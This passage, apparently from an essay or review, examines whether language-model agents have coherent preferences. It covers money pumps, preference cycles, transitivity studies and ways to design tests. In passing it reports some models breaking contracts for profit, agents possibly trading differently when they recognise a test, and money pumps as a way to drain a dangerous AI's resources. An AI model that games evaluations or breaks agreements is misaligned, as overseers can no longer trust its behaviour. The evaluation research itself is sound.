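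|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Forecast 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Forecast 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| **Likeliest answer** | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| **Weighted average** | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

A model that always gives its likeliest answer will put the chance of a win at 30%, a draw at 40% and "win or draw" at 30%. An exploiter can sell it two tickets that each pay $100, one on a win for $30 and one on a draw for $40, and buy from it a $100 ticket on "win or draw" for $30. The payouts cancel, so the model loses $40 whatever the result. A person with the same doubts would average the forecasts, and the average for "win or draw" would equal the sum of the averages for a win and a draw. Goldstein attributes the difference to the model picking the words most likely to follow the question, while a rational bettor works out an expected value.

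His argument about preferences has the same structure. Here the model spreads its probability over four rankings of three options. The last three columns show how much probability supports each choice.

| Ranking | Probability | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A > B > C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | |
| B > C > A | 0.2 | | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C > A > B | 0.2 | 0.2 | | 0.2 |
| C > B > A | 0.2 | | | 0.2 |
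| **Total** | 1.0 | **0.6** | **0.6** | **0.6** |

Every ranking in the table is transitive, but a model that picks the most likely answer chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. This is Condorcet's paradox from voting theory, in which majority preferences can form a cycle even though no single voter's preferences do.

Chatbots usually sample their answers instead of always picking the most likely one. If each answer is an independent draw from the table, the model accepts all three of the dean's swaps with probability $0.6^3 = 0.216$. An exploiter who can repeat each offer in a new session until the model accepts will eventually complete the loop, after five offers on average. Repeating offers would also work against an agent that has one fixed ranking but occasionally makes mistakes, so a tester has to allow for noise.

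### Whether the assumptions hold

Goldstein assumes that the model's probabilities are semantically coherent, meaning they depend on what the words say. The probability of "yes" to "Is A true?" should equal the probability of "no" to "Is A not true?", and all the answers about A, B and C should come from a single table of rankings. He also assumes that the model stays uncertain, with its probability spread over several rankings.

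Goldstein defends both assumptions by pointing to how models learn. People's writing is mostly logical and expresses many different opinions, so a model that predicts it accurately should be semantically coherent and uncertain too. Developers also penalise extreme predictions during training. He accepts that a model could avoid the cycle by answering "A or B?" and "B or C?" normally, then deriving its answer to "A or C?" from those two answers. But he expects this to make the model worse at predicting text.

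The two assumptions do not guarantee a cycle. Suppose the model assigns probability 0.4 to A > B > C, 0.3 to A > C > B and 0.3 to B > A > C. No ranking has half the probability, yet the likeliest answers are A over B, B over C and A over C, which are transitive. If we choose the probabilities of the six possible rankings at random, the likeliest answers form a cycle only about one time in 16. A larger set of options gives more chances for a cycle, since 50 options contain 19,600 groups of three, but the rankings may still differ in a way that prevents cycles. For example, each ranking might have a different ideal level of risk and place options closer to that level higher. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority preferences based on such rankings never form a cycle.

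Goldstein's appeal to training is also weaker for models trained by reinforcement learning. He calls such training irrelevant because the model still produces words according to their probabilities. But his assumptions are about what those probabilities are, and reinforcement learning can push almost all the probability onto one answer because it rewards a model for good answers, not for matching the range of things people write. A model that reasons before answering can also write out the three football forecasts, average them, and then predict the expected value, "21%", as the next word with a probability close to 1.

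The evidence from actual models is mixed. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested a view much like Goldstein's on seven open-weight models. In each of four tasks, the models compared every pair from a set of 50 items, in both orders and with several wordings. The tasks were to choose the larger city, the isotope with the longer half-life, the funnier joke, and the person to sacrifice to a runaway car.

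If a model has one ranking plus random noise, and it picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 70% of the time. Nearly all combinations of model and task violated this condition by more than chance would explain. Some violations were full cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

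Chawla and colleagues then estimated how many rankings each model was effectively mixing, where 1 means it used only one. These are the results for four of the models.

| Model | Who to sacrifice | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64 | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |

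The fits for DeepSeek on jokes and Qwen on half-lives were unreliable. DeepSeek-R1 14B and GPT-OSS 20B are reasoning models, and both mixed rankings in every task, so learning to reason does not by itself remove the uncertainty that Goldstein describes. But Gemma 4 31B used a single ranking in three of the four tasks, which we should not expect if Goldstein's argument is right. Gemma's answers in those tasks still violated the condition for one ranking plus random noise, so a mixture of rankings can't be the whole explanation. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that noise that affects several comparisons the same way could look like a mixture.

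Other results fit Goldstein's argument less well. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) tested ten Llama models on choices between gambles and found a few cases of intransitivity, all in versions trained for chat or for following instructions. The base models showed none, although his argument should apply most clearly to them because they are trained only to predict the next word. Four of the twelve models that Buchanan and Foster questioned in fresh sessions had no cycles either.

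A model can also be exploitable for a different reason. In Andrews and Sarkar's study, GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts hardly varied from run to run but were still inconsistent with one another, apparently because the model treated logically related questions as unrelated. Goldstein has therefore identified one way a model can lose money across separate sessions, but not a limit that applies to every next-word predictor.

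### The model and the context as agents

Goldstein restricts his argument to separate sessions. If a conversation already contains the answers 30% for a win and 40% for a draw, a strong model can calculate that "win or draw" must be 70%. He therefore distinguishes the agent of the model, whose beliefs and desires would have to appear in all its sessions, from the agent of the context, which exists only within one conversation. A model might fail to be the first kind of agent even if each of its conversations contains a coherent agent.

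If the model in his table of rankings always gives answers consistent with what its earlier answers in a conversation imply, its final ranking depends on which questions come first.

| Opening questions | Answers | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A or B? B or C? | A, B | A > B > C |
| B or C? C or A? | B, C | B > C > A |
| C or A? A or B? | C, A | C > A > B |

No one can pump any of these conversations by itself. But if the trades in all three go through one account, an exploiter can offer C in exchange for A where the model ranks C first, then B for C where it ranks B first, then A− for B where it ranks A first. The account's owner has then paid for a contract they already had. So even if every conversation is coherent, the larger system of model, sessions and account may not be.

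Goldstein compares a model that stays consistent with its transcript to a resolute chooser. A resolute chooser with cyclic preferences who has chosen A over B and B over C might then choose A over C, despite preferring C to A. He leaves open whether the model's first answers create coherent preferences or override cyclic ones. Unlike a resolute chooser, who makes a plan, the model only stays consistent with answers it happened to give. Because the exploiter asks the questions, it can steer the model towards a ranking that suits the exploiter.

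Goldstein suggests that people could use money pumps to take resources from a dangerous AI system, even one that knew it was exploitable, and that short conversations may therefore be safer than long ones. Money pumps would work best against a system whose sessions share resources but not records. A simple log of past trades might be enough to stop them.

### Stable preferences or agreement with the transcript

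An agent that refuses to complete a loop may have a stable ranking, or it may be choosing whatever fits the earlier text in its context. Two sets of experiments suggest that this text strongly influences its choices.

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then let it answer again, usually after showing it advice from an invented second model. Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when they hid its first answer and 13.1% of the time when they left it visible. Without any advice, it never changed an answer it could see.

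Gemma seems to have given extra weight to its own past answers while still checking them against the question. In an easier task, it had to say which of two numbers was even, and the experimenters sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. It corrected the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, but changed its real answer only 8.8% of the time. The visible answer also stopped influencing Gemma when the prompt attributed it to another model. A choice between two contracts has no correct answer to check against, so the transcript could matter even more.

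*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested what happens when someone misreports a model's choice. Fifteen models picked the better of two chatbot replies and explained why. The next message calmly thanked them for choosing the other one and asked for more detail. Nine models almost always objected, while the other six accepted the false report between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. When the models gave only the label of their choice, with no explanation, four accepted the false report significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still almost always objected. A trading log that records only "accepted" or "refused" similarly leaves out the reasons for a choice, so an agent may depend on such a log without being able to tell whether it is accurate.

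Wu also described some of the models' choices correctly but explicitly pressured the models to change them. Across thirteen models, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time. An exploiter who can argue could therefore undo much of the consistency that a transcript provides, so a tester should fix the wording of the offers in advance.

The tester can offer the agent the same choice between A and C after three different histories to check whether its preference is stable or depends on agreeing with the earlier text.

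| Earlier choices in the context | Agent that stably prefers A to C | Agent that follows the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| None | A | Either |
| A over B, B over C | A | A |
| B over A, C over B | A | C |

The tester will usually have to write some of these histories, and Wu's results show that some models object to choices they did not make. Both agents in the table are safe from the pump within one conversation, but only the agent with the stable preference is predictable in the next one.

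### Decisions with carried-over state

Lee and Park measured how often models change a decision when they see their own earlier answer. They used eight everyday dilemmas about student life, written in Korean, and ran each one ten times. The models had to sort the information into facts, assumptions and emotions before choosing an action. In one condition, the software then showed the model its first answer and asked it to decide again. The flip rate is the share of matched pairs in which the two decisions differed.

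| Models | Flip rate without the earlier answer | Flip rate with the earlier answer | Models that never flipped with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 newer models | 0.385 | 0.069 | 6 of 12 |
| 19 older models | | 0.01 to 0.85, depending on the model | 0 of 19 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro accounts for most of the remaining flips among the newer models, with a rate of 0.644. The other eleven average less than 0.02.

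The fall from 0.385 to 0.069 makes the benefit of carrying answers forward look larger than it probably is. In a later comparison, the same newer models flipped at a rate of only 0.080 when they answered freely, without sorting the information first. Much of the improvement may therefore come from removing instability caused by the structured format. Lee and Park also left a thirteenth model, GPT-4.1 mini, out of their main results, partly because its developer had announced its retirement just before data collection began, but also because it behaved unusually in the study. They report that including it does not change the direction of the main findings.

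A low flip rate does not show that a model would resist a money pump. The models faced the same decision repeatedly, with no trades and nothing to lose. An agent that always chooses A over B, B over C and C over A has a flip rate of zero, yet it is the easiest agent to exploit because the exploiter can predict every choice.

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run a money pump on a language model with holdings that carry over from one trade to the next. The closest work, *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), had models make contracts with partners who might break them. The models responded in kind to a partner's defection in 89.5% to 100% of the relevant games, and kept honouring a broken contract in at most 22.2%. Some of the strongest models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, earned high profits partly by breaking contracts themselves.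 The responses to defection show some resistance to being cheated, but the exploiter in a money pump keeps every promise and profits only from the agent's own choices.

*Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) had two agents play multi-stage contract games with instructions to maximise profit. Their investment and signing decisions matched the game-theoretic equilibrium under every type of contract. This suggests they can take later stages into account, at least in short games with clear payoffs. But the experiment gave the agents their goal, so it could not reveal a cycle in their own preferences.

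### Crossing memory with holdings

A tester could begin to fill this gap with eight versions of the standard pump, in which the dean offers C for A, B for C, and then A− for B. The versions combine four kinds of memory with two kinds of holdings. With shared holdings, all the trades affect one professor's account. With separate holdings, three professors, one holding A, one C and one B, give the agent identical instructions, and it decides on one swap for each. Every prompt states the current contract and balance, so an agent without memory still has this information.

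| Memory | Shared holdings | Separate holdings |
|---|---|---|
| None | Do sessions that know nothing of each other lose their owner's money? | Do the model's choices form a cycle when nobody can lose by it? |
| Transcript | Does an agent pay to complete a loop that it can see? | Do trades for other people change the agent's choice? |
| Summary | Does the agent still avoid the loop when it has only a short account of its trades? | Does a short account of other people's trades change its choice? |
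| Persistent store | Does the agent save, find and use a record of its own trades? | Do records of one person's trades affect another's? |

The main result in each cell is how often the agent accepts the last swap after accepting the first two. Suppose it usually accepts without memory but refuses when it has a transcript and a shared account. It may be protecting the account, or it may only be staying consistent with the transcript, in which it chose C over A and B over C. Testing the agent with separate holdings can distinguish these explanations. The professor who holds B never had A, so an agent that protects accounts has no reason to refuse the last swap, but one that follows the transcript will still refuse.

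A fair money pump tells the agent the whole decision tree, so an agent without memory can still work out its earlier choices. If it sees that it holds B, it can infer that it started with A and accepted two swaps, and it can then avoid the loop. The tester should therefore run the cells without memory both with the tree and without it. If the agent loses with the tree, it did not act on a history it could have worked out. A loss without the tree shows how sessions behave when they don't know about each other, which is useful to know about a service that handles one account through many short sessions.

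If the model in Goldstein's table samples its answers independently, it has a more than 99% chance of completing at least one loop in twenty runs with shared holdings and no memory. If the same model completes none in twenty runs with a transcript, the transcript is almost certainly the reason.

An accurate summary can still leave out a fact the agent needs to notice the loop. For example, "Two swaps made, no fees paid, now holding B" omits that the account started with A. The tester should compare the agent's choices with and without that fact in the summary, and should also let the agent write its own summary, since it may not realise what it will need to know later.

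If the agent has a persistent store, the log should show whether it saved the starting contract, whether it retrieved that record before the last offer, and what it did next. An agent that never saved the record needs a different repair from one that read it and paid anyway. The tester should also try simultaneous offers. If two sessions share an account and each values its ticket at $0.60, one can buy the rain ticket and the other the no-rain ticket before either has saved its purchase.

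## What failing or passing a test shows

Suppose an agent can read its whole transcript, trades for a single account, and still pays the dean to get contract A back. It may have a preference cycle, or it may have chosen by mistake, misread an offer, or decided that the dollars were not real. Any of these could produce the same loss, so the tester needs further runs to find out which one did.

### Other explanations for the same loss

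| Explanation | Control | What the tester sees if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Stable preference cycle | Repeat the pump with new wording and a different starting contract | The agent pays whichever contract it starts with |
| Random error | Repeat the same run many times | Most runs end without a loss |
| Short foresight | Compare the standard pump with the upfront pump | The agent pays only in the standard pump |
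| Misreading the offers | Ask after the run what the agent holds and what it has paid | It gives the wrong contract or the wrong amount |
| Indifference to play money | Offer A− for A by itself | The agent accepts, knowing that it has paid for nothing |
| Motives triggered by wording or setting | Keep wording and setting the same for all three offers | The losses stop |
| Preferences that change between offers | In separate runs, collect all three comparisons at each point in the sequence | The agent has an orderly ranking at each point, but not always the same one |
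| Recognition of the exercise as a test | Hide the same trades in ordinary work | The agent trades differently |

Short foresight can make a cycle costly, but it does not cause the loss by itself.

Offering the agent A− in exchange for A is the easiest control, so it makes sense to run it first. An agent that accepts may not care about the fee or may not have understood the offer, so the tester should also ask it what it now holds. Goldstein gives the example of a casino game in which a model starts with $1,000 and names prices for bets. He notes that the model might not value casino money, and that its willingness to give up that money for goals outside the game would reveal this.

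Recognition of the test is harder to control for because it can produce a pass as easily as a loss. Language models learn from textbooks, where the money pump is a standard example. An agent that recognises the pump may refuse the last swap because it knows the approved answer, or play along because it thinks the tester wants a demonstration. To disguise the test, the tester can give the same three swaps to an agent that is handling travel bookings, with hours of other work between them and no letters A, B and C. If the agent pays in the disguised version but not in the bare one, passing the bare one is weak evidence of how it will trade at work. It is also useful to ask the agent what it thought the exercise was for, but only after the last trade, since the question could reveal the test.

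### How often mistakes complete the loop

An agent that ranks A over B over C should refuse the dean's first swap, C for A. Suppose it gives the wrong answer to any offer 10% of the time, independently of its other answers. It then accepts all three swaps with probability

$$0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.081$$

Only the first trade is a mistake. Once the agent holds C, it is right to take B and then pay a small fee to trade B for A. It loses the fee because it is correcting its first trade.

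An agent without cyclic preferences that makes mistakes in 10% of its choices has an 82% chance of completing the loop at least once in 20 runs, so a few losses don't prove that an agent's preferences are cyclic. An agent with cyclic preferences and the same error rate completes the loop with probability $0.9^3 = 0.729$, or in about 15 of 20 runs.

A higher error rate would not close this gap. If an agent with one ranking errs at rate $e$ on every offer, it completes the loop with probability at most $e(1-e)^2$. This bound peaks at 4/27, or about 15%, when $e$ is one-third.

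An agent that draws one of several rankings at random before each answer can lose more often. Each orderly ranking favours at most two of the dean's three swaps, so the three acceptance probabilities add up to at most 2. The chance that the agent accepts all three swaps is the product of these probabilities, which is at most $(2/3)^3$, or about 30%. The model in Goldstein's table of rankings reaches 22%. An agent with a single ranking could get close to 50%, but not above it, if its mistakes fell almost entirely on one swap.

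These limits assume that the agent's answers depend on the contracts rather than on a general liking for new offers. To check this, the tester can run the loop backwards, offering B for A, C for B and then A− for C.

| Agent | Completes the dean's loop | Completes the reverse loop |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks A over B over C, errs 10% of the time | 8.1% | 0.9% |
| Tosses a coin at every offer | 12.5% | 12.5% |
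| Has the cycle, errs 10% of the time | 72.9% | 0.1% |
| Accepts nine offers in ten, whatever they are | 72.9% | 72.9% |

Without the reverse loop, the tester could not tell an agent with a cycle from one that says yes to almost everything.

### Statistical tests of transitivity

Psychologists faced the problem of noisy choices long before anyone tested language models. Their solution is to state transitivity as a condition on probabilities. Let $P_{AB}$ be the probability that an agent chooses A over B. Weak stochastic transitivity requires, for any three options, that

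$$P_{AB} \ge \tfrac12 \ \text{ and } \ P_{BC} \ge \tfrac12 \;\Rightarrow\; P_{AC} \ge \tfrac12$$

If this holds, one ranking predicts the agent's more likely answer to every question. A different condition tests whether the agent could be drawing from a mixture of orderly rankings:

$$P_{AB} + P_{BC} - P_{AC} \le 1$$

Suppose 90% of the draws rank A above B and 90% rank B above C. Then at least 80% must do both, and those draws also rank A above C.

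An agent's more likely choices can fit a single ranking even when no mixture of rankings fits its choice probabilities. This happens if it always chooses A over B and B over C but tosses a coin between A and C. The reverse happens if it chooses A over B with probability 0.6, B over C with probability 0.6, and A over C with probability 0.4. A mixture of rankings fits these probabilities, but the more likely choices form a cycle.

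A tester has to judge from a limited number of answers whether the underlying probabilities meet a condition. One way is to compute a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the answers. Under one hypothesis the probabilities meet the condition, and under the other they can take any values.

*Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* applied this method to its ten Llama models. The models chose between gambles, such as a 7/24 chance of $5.00 and an 8/24 chance of $4.75, which came in five sets of five and in six formats. They made each of the 60,000 choices in a separate trial, with no memory of the others. Of the 600 resulting Bayes factors, 11 favoured intransitivity by more than about three to one. Ten of these concerned the mixture condition and one concerned weak stochastic transitivity. Seven of the 11 came from Llama 3 8B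 Instruct, and six came from the format that combined dollar signs with percentages.

Three to one is a lenient threshold, so a few of the 11 could be due to chance. The base models' lack of violations may also mean less than it seems to. The study pooled both orders of each pair, so a model that always picked the gamble listed first would score exactly 50% on every pair and satisfy both conditions, as would a model that chose by coin toss.

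Members of the same group have since tested larger models on moral questions. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairs of one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which was morally worse. Each description violated one of seven principles, such as fairness or loyalty. Six levels of severity and two presentation orders produced 12 sets of choices for each model, or 60 in all. The researchers read the probabilities of answering "1" or "2" directly from the model instead of estimating them from repeated answers. None of the models reasoned before answering.

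Weak stochastic transitivity held in 36 of the 60 sets, and the mixture condition held in 13. Only eight sets passed a stricter version of the single-ranking test, which requires the model to follow the ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair, and six of those eight were from GPT-5.2. Reversing the order within each pair changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one comparison, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst kind of wrongdoing in one order and the second least bad in the other.

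When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a single ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the mixture test on these averages, although it had failed the test in every separate set.

A small example shows how averaging can do this.

| | A over B | B over C | A over C | More likely answers |
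|---|---|---|---|---|
| First presentation order | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | Cycle |
| Reversed order | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | Cycle in the opposite direction |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | A, then B, then C |

An agent's preferences can form a cycle when options are presented in one order, yet average out to a consistent ranking across orders. An exploiter could use the order that produces the cycle every time, so a tester should check for cycles within each order before averaging.

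### Passing without orderly preferences

An agent that refuses every trade keeps contract A and all its money, but it could still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Two other habits also prevent such cyclic preferences from being exploited.

| How the agent avoids the loss | What it forgoes | Trade that reveals the habit |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses every trade | All improvements, even free ones | A for A plus $20 |
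| Favours whatever it holds | Improvements too small to overcome the bias | The same swap in both directions, in runs with different starting contracts |
| Refuses to pay for anything it has held before | Reversals it has good reason to make | The original hotel booking, after a storm warning for the new city |

These habits can cost more than the pump would. Suppose the professor can also pay $20 to exchange a parking space worth $50 to him for one worth $200. If he refuses, he forgoes a gain of $130, more than twice what the dean would take from him in a full round of swaps. A tester who counted only losses to the exploiter would find no fault in his choices.

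A test should therefore include trades worth taking and count how many the agent turns down. The tester usually doesn't know the agent's preferences in advance, so the safest trades to include are ones that leave the agent better off however it ranks the contracts, such as a swap for the same contract plus some money. Some should charge a fee and return something clearly worth more, because an agent that accepts free gifts may still have a rule against paying. Mixing these trades with those in the money pump also makes it harder for the agent to pass by treating every offer as a trick.

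To find a cycle behind one of these habits, the tester can ask for the three comparisons in separate runs, without giving the agent anything to hold. An agent that spots loops will not see one in any single run. If the comparisons form a cycle and the agent still takes the worthwhile trades while avoiding the pump, the tester has learned that the agent can protect itself from this pump, which is useful to its owner. The tester has not learned that the agent's preferences are coherent.

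### What people do when they lose

Economists have run something close to a money pump on people. It relies on preference reversals, in which someone chooses one lottery ticket over another but puts a higher price on the ticket they rejected. In an example from *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, 2016), a person with $2 prefers a ticket that will probably win a small prize to one that might win a large prize, but values the likely winner at $3 and the long shot at $5. A trader sells them the long shot for $5, swaps it for the likely winner, and buys that ticket back for $3, leaving the person with no ticket and no money.

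Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, made trades of this kind with their subjects. With a limit of two transactions per person, reversals fell from 39 before trading to 5 afterwards. In a group with no limit, reversals fell from 55 to 1 after three transactions. Arkes and colleagues found three other studies of what reversals cost. In one, the share of choices that were reversals began at 33%, halved after three rounds and fell below 5% after nine. In another, trading cut the average cost of a reversal by 39% but did not make reversals less common.

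Arkes and colleagues found only four such studies in a search of 1,036 articles on preference reversals. In 107 articles on money pumps and Dutch books, they found no case of a person being continually exploited through a preference cycle. They also asked a mailing list of about 1,000 researchers for evidence that incoherence makes people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. They received ten suggestions, only one of which deserved a closer look. They accept that this lack of evidence does not show that incoherence is harmless. Researchers may have thought the harm too obvious to test, or found none and not published the result.

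The word "continually" matters because Chu and Chu's subjects did lose money, but only for a few transactions. In Gustafsson's view, people who escape by revising their preferences have conceded that something was wrong with the original ones. That seems right, at least when they change the preferences themselves and not just how they trade. But this concession doesn't make their losses any larger, and Arkes and colleagues are mainly asking whether incoherence does people much harm.

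These findings are less reassuring about language models. A person who has lost money in two transactions remembers it the next day, but a model can learn the same lesson from its transcript and lose it when the session ends. An exploiter could then repeat the trades in a new session. A tester can check for this by running the money pump several times in one session, then once more in a fresh one. If the losses stop and then return, the agent learned to avoid the pump in the first session, but its owner can't count on it to do so in later ones.

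### One objective or several motives

Suppose the dean stresses salary when he offers C, and rank when he offers B and then A. Consider an agent that judges the contracts by whichever attribute the dean stresses. It prefers C to B and B to A on salary, and A to B and B to C on rank. It will accept all three swaps, although neither preference order contains a cycle. The tester can distinguish this agent from one with a true cycle by stressing the same attribute in every offer. The table covers only agents that choose myopically and make no mistakes.

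| What drives the agent's choices | Every offer stresses salary | Every offer stresses rank | Emphasis switches after the first swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ranking, with A first | Keeps A | Keeps A | Keeps A |
| A separate ranking for each emphasis | Ends with C | Keeps A | Pays for A |
| A preference cycle | Pays for A | Pays for A | Pays for A |

An agent that loses only when the emphasis switches behaves as if it had several motives and acted on different ones in different contexts. This is evidence against one fixed ranking of the three contracts, but the agent may still have a single objective, because one rule can produce different choices in different settings. Arkes and colleagues borrow an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a polite dinner guest takes an apple if there are two in the basket but not if there is only one. The choices alone look inconsistent, but the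 guest follows one rule throughout, which is not to take the last piece before everyone has had some. Similarly, an agent that always tries to give the other party what they seem to want might choose by salary with one dean and by rank with another.

The emphasis may also give the agent information. If the dean keeps mentioning salary, the agent may infer that professors at this university badly need the money. Some cues do not correspond to any motive. Buchanan and Foster distinguish coherence about economic content from indifference to features with no economic meaning, such as which letter labels a portfolio. A model that prefers whichever option is labeled A has a bias, and calling that bias a desire would not help explain its choices.

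Chawla and colleagues provide the best evidence so far that a model's choices can come from several rankings. They withheld all the answers for one-fifth of the pairs, fitted statistical models to the rest, and then predicted the withheld answers. The statistical models that allowed several rankings usually predicted at least as well as those that allowed only one, with the largest improvements on moral dilemmas and half-lives. The choices also still violated a single ranking when the researchers analysed each prompt wording and presentation order separately, so changes of wording between questions cannot fully explain the violations.

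But a model can have several inferred rankings without having several motives. In a task comparing city populations, two of the rankings inferred for DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third out of 50 cities, while the ranking with the most weight placed it 41st. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States. The model seems to have been confused about Denver, and it is hard to see how rival desires could explain the difference. Chawla and colleagues interpret the rankings in moral tasks as distinct systems of value and those in factual tasks as structured confusion. They acknowledge that nobody has yet checked the inferred rankings against other evidence, such as the models' written reasoning or internal activity.

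A tester could look for such evidence in the agent's behaviour. If salary is a motive that certain wording triggers, the same wording should affect choices between jobs the agent has never seen, and the agent should give up something else it values to act on that motive. The agent's attitude to its own later choices would be even more informative. While the offers stress salary, the tester can propose a binding agreement to keep contract C and warn the agent that later offers will stress rank. An agent with one context-sensitive objective has no reason to pay for the agreement, because it approves of choosing by rank when the offers stress rank. An agent with competing motives might pay to stop its later self from undoing its choice.

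A pass is weaker evidence about inner organisation than a failure. Several motives may agree about the three contracts on offer, or the wording of the test may trigger only one of them. A rule against buying things back can also hide a conflict that would appear if the trades didn't form a loop. Even an orderly ranking can come from a process that has nothing to do with the supposed objective. For example, an agent that sorted contracts alphabetically would be safe from every pump in this literature that starts from a preference cycle. Wasson and colleagues stress this point about moral values. A process that ranks the wrongs always produces choices that fit a ranking, but a process with no moral content can produce such choices too.

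### Whether losses push agents towards coherence

An agent that repeatedly pays to make trades that return it to where it started has less left for whatever else it wants. If it notices the loss, it has a reason to change; otherwise, its owner may replace it, or competitors that lose less this way may outlast it. This is the usual argument for expecting advanced agents to become coherent. It supports conclusions about survival better than conclusions about rationality, because it applies whether or not the agent was at fault.

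Some evidence fits the prediction. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that as language models became more capable, their preference cycles became rarer and their preferences became more confident across a wide range of outcomes. The paper assumes that a single noisy ranking can represent each model's preferences. Chawla and colleagues reject that assumption, but the fall in cycles does not depend on how well the ranking fits.

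However, nobody was pumping these models for money, so losses to exploiters probably do not explain the trend. Training is a more likely cause. In the standard method of training on human preferences, a reward model gives each answer a single number, and rankings based on those numbers cannot form a cycle. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that this is an even stronger consistency requirement than GARP. Coherence can also improve as a by-product of training for something else. Andrews cites work by Chandak and colleagues, who rewarded a model for forecasts that came true. Its forecasts also became less exploitable on a separate test of consistency.

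Being exploited probably puts only weak pressure on an agent to become coherent. A deployed model normally does not change when it loses money. Someone has to notice the loss, trace it to a cycle in the model's preferences and retrain the model, and a loss of a few dollars a month may never attract attention. Even if someone does notice, the easiest fix is often to log past trades or limit fees, which stops the loss but leaves the cycle in place. An agent that can change its own preferences could also stop minding the fee. Pressure to stop losing money is therefore different from pressure to have a utility function.

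Incoherent choices can be more successful than coherent ones. Arkes and colleagues describe a model of a foraging animal that must avoid starvation and predators. When its energy reserves are between 15 and 38 on a scale that ends at 40, its best choices among three feeding places form a cycle. They also cite an experiment with more than 800 people, in which those who violated expected utility theory and consistency over time earned more on average than those who did not. Neither case involved an exploiter, so they do not show that a cycle is safe in a market. But an agent that rarely meets exploiters might do worse overall if removing its cycles weakened skills it uses every day.

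Training may not always push models toward coherent preferences either. The survey describes newer methods that drop the single reward number and allow for cyclic preferences, partly because the people giving feedback disagree with one another. It found no study that had tested the resulting models for GARP violations. It also notes that language models' results on such tests vary with the prompt, the model, the version and the subject.

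On this evidence, training an agent for one consistently measured goal pushes it towards coherence, and can do so even if nobody exploits it. Exploitation adds much to this pressure only if losses are frequent and someone who can change the agent sees them. An agent that trades all day against strangers and is trained on its profit meets both conditions, while a chatbot that compares job offers for a different person each time meets neither.

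### Beliefs, desires and bad aims

The discussion so far has assumed that the agent has preferences, even if they are disorderly. Goldstein questions this assumption for language models. He starts from theories on which a system has beliefs and desires if they explain its behaviour better than the alternatives do. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes two closely related versions. Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett ask whether others can interpret the system's behaviour as rational given certain beliefs and desires. Dispositionalists ask whether the system's tendencies, taken together, are those of a being that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires.

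Goldstein does not think that one inconsistency shows that a system lacks beliefs and desires. He imagines an organism that maximises expected utility 95% of the time and chooses at random otherwise. In his view it still has beliefs and desires, because the best explanation of its behaviour is that it more or less maximises utility. People have them too, since psychologists can explain their lapses by specific biases that interfere with otherwise sensible decisions. But he thinks a better explanation of a language model's failures is that the model produces words according to their probabilities.

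That explanation can be given for every language model, including one that never loses money. If it rules out beliefs and desires, it does so whether or not the model can be exploited, so the money pump adds little. The explanation is also of limited use to anyone dealing with the agent. Knowing that the agent wants the higher salary may help them predict which of two unfamiliar jobs it will take, but knowing that it follows word probabilities doesn't help until someone runs the model. Goldstein himself says that much depends on how widespread the failures are, and suggests that behaving coherently as often as people do might be enough.

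Other philosophers examine a system's internal states. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider several theories of what makes an internal state represent something, and argue that language models meet key conditions of these theories. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* lists four conditions for counting a representation as a belief: it should be accurate, fit together with the system's other representations, occur across different domains, and help to guide what the system does. A Dutch book is evidence mainly about the second condition and provides little evidence about accuracy. The second condition allows some inconsistency, so on this view too a single sure loss does not show that a system has no beliefs.

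For most practical purposes, the tester doesn't need to settle whether the agent has incoherent desires or no desires at all. Either way, an owner whose agent pays $60 to end up where it started has the same problem.

Coherence does not make an agent's beliefs true. Arkes and colleagues compare two people's views about whether HIV causes AIDS. One gives a 99% probability that it does not and 1% that it does, which is coherent. The other gives 99.9% that it does and 1% that it does not. These add up to 100.9%, so an exploiter could sell this person a ticket on each possibility, each paying $1 if correct, and make a sure profit of 0.9 cents. The coherent view is far more dangerous. A similar belief in the South African government delayed a treatment programme, leading to an estimated 330,000 deaths.

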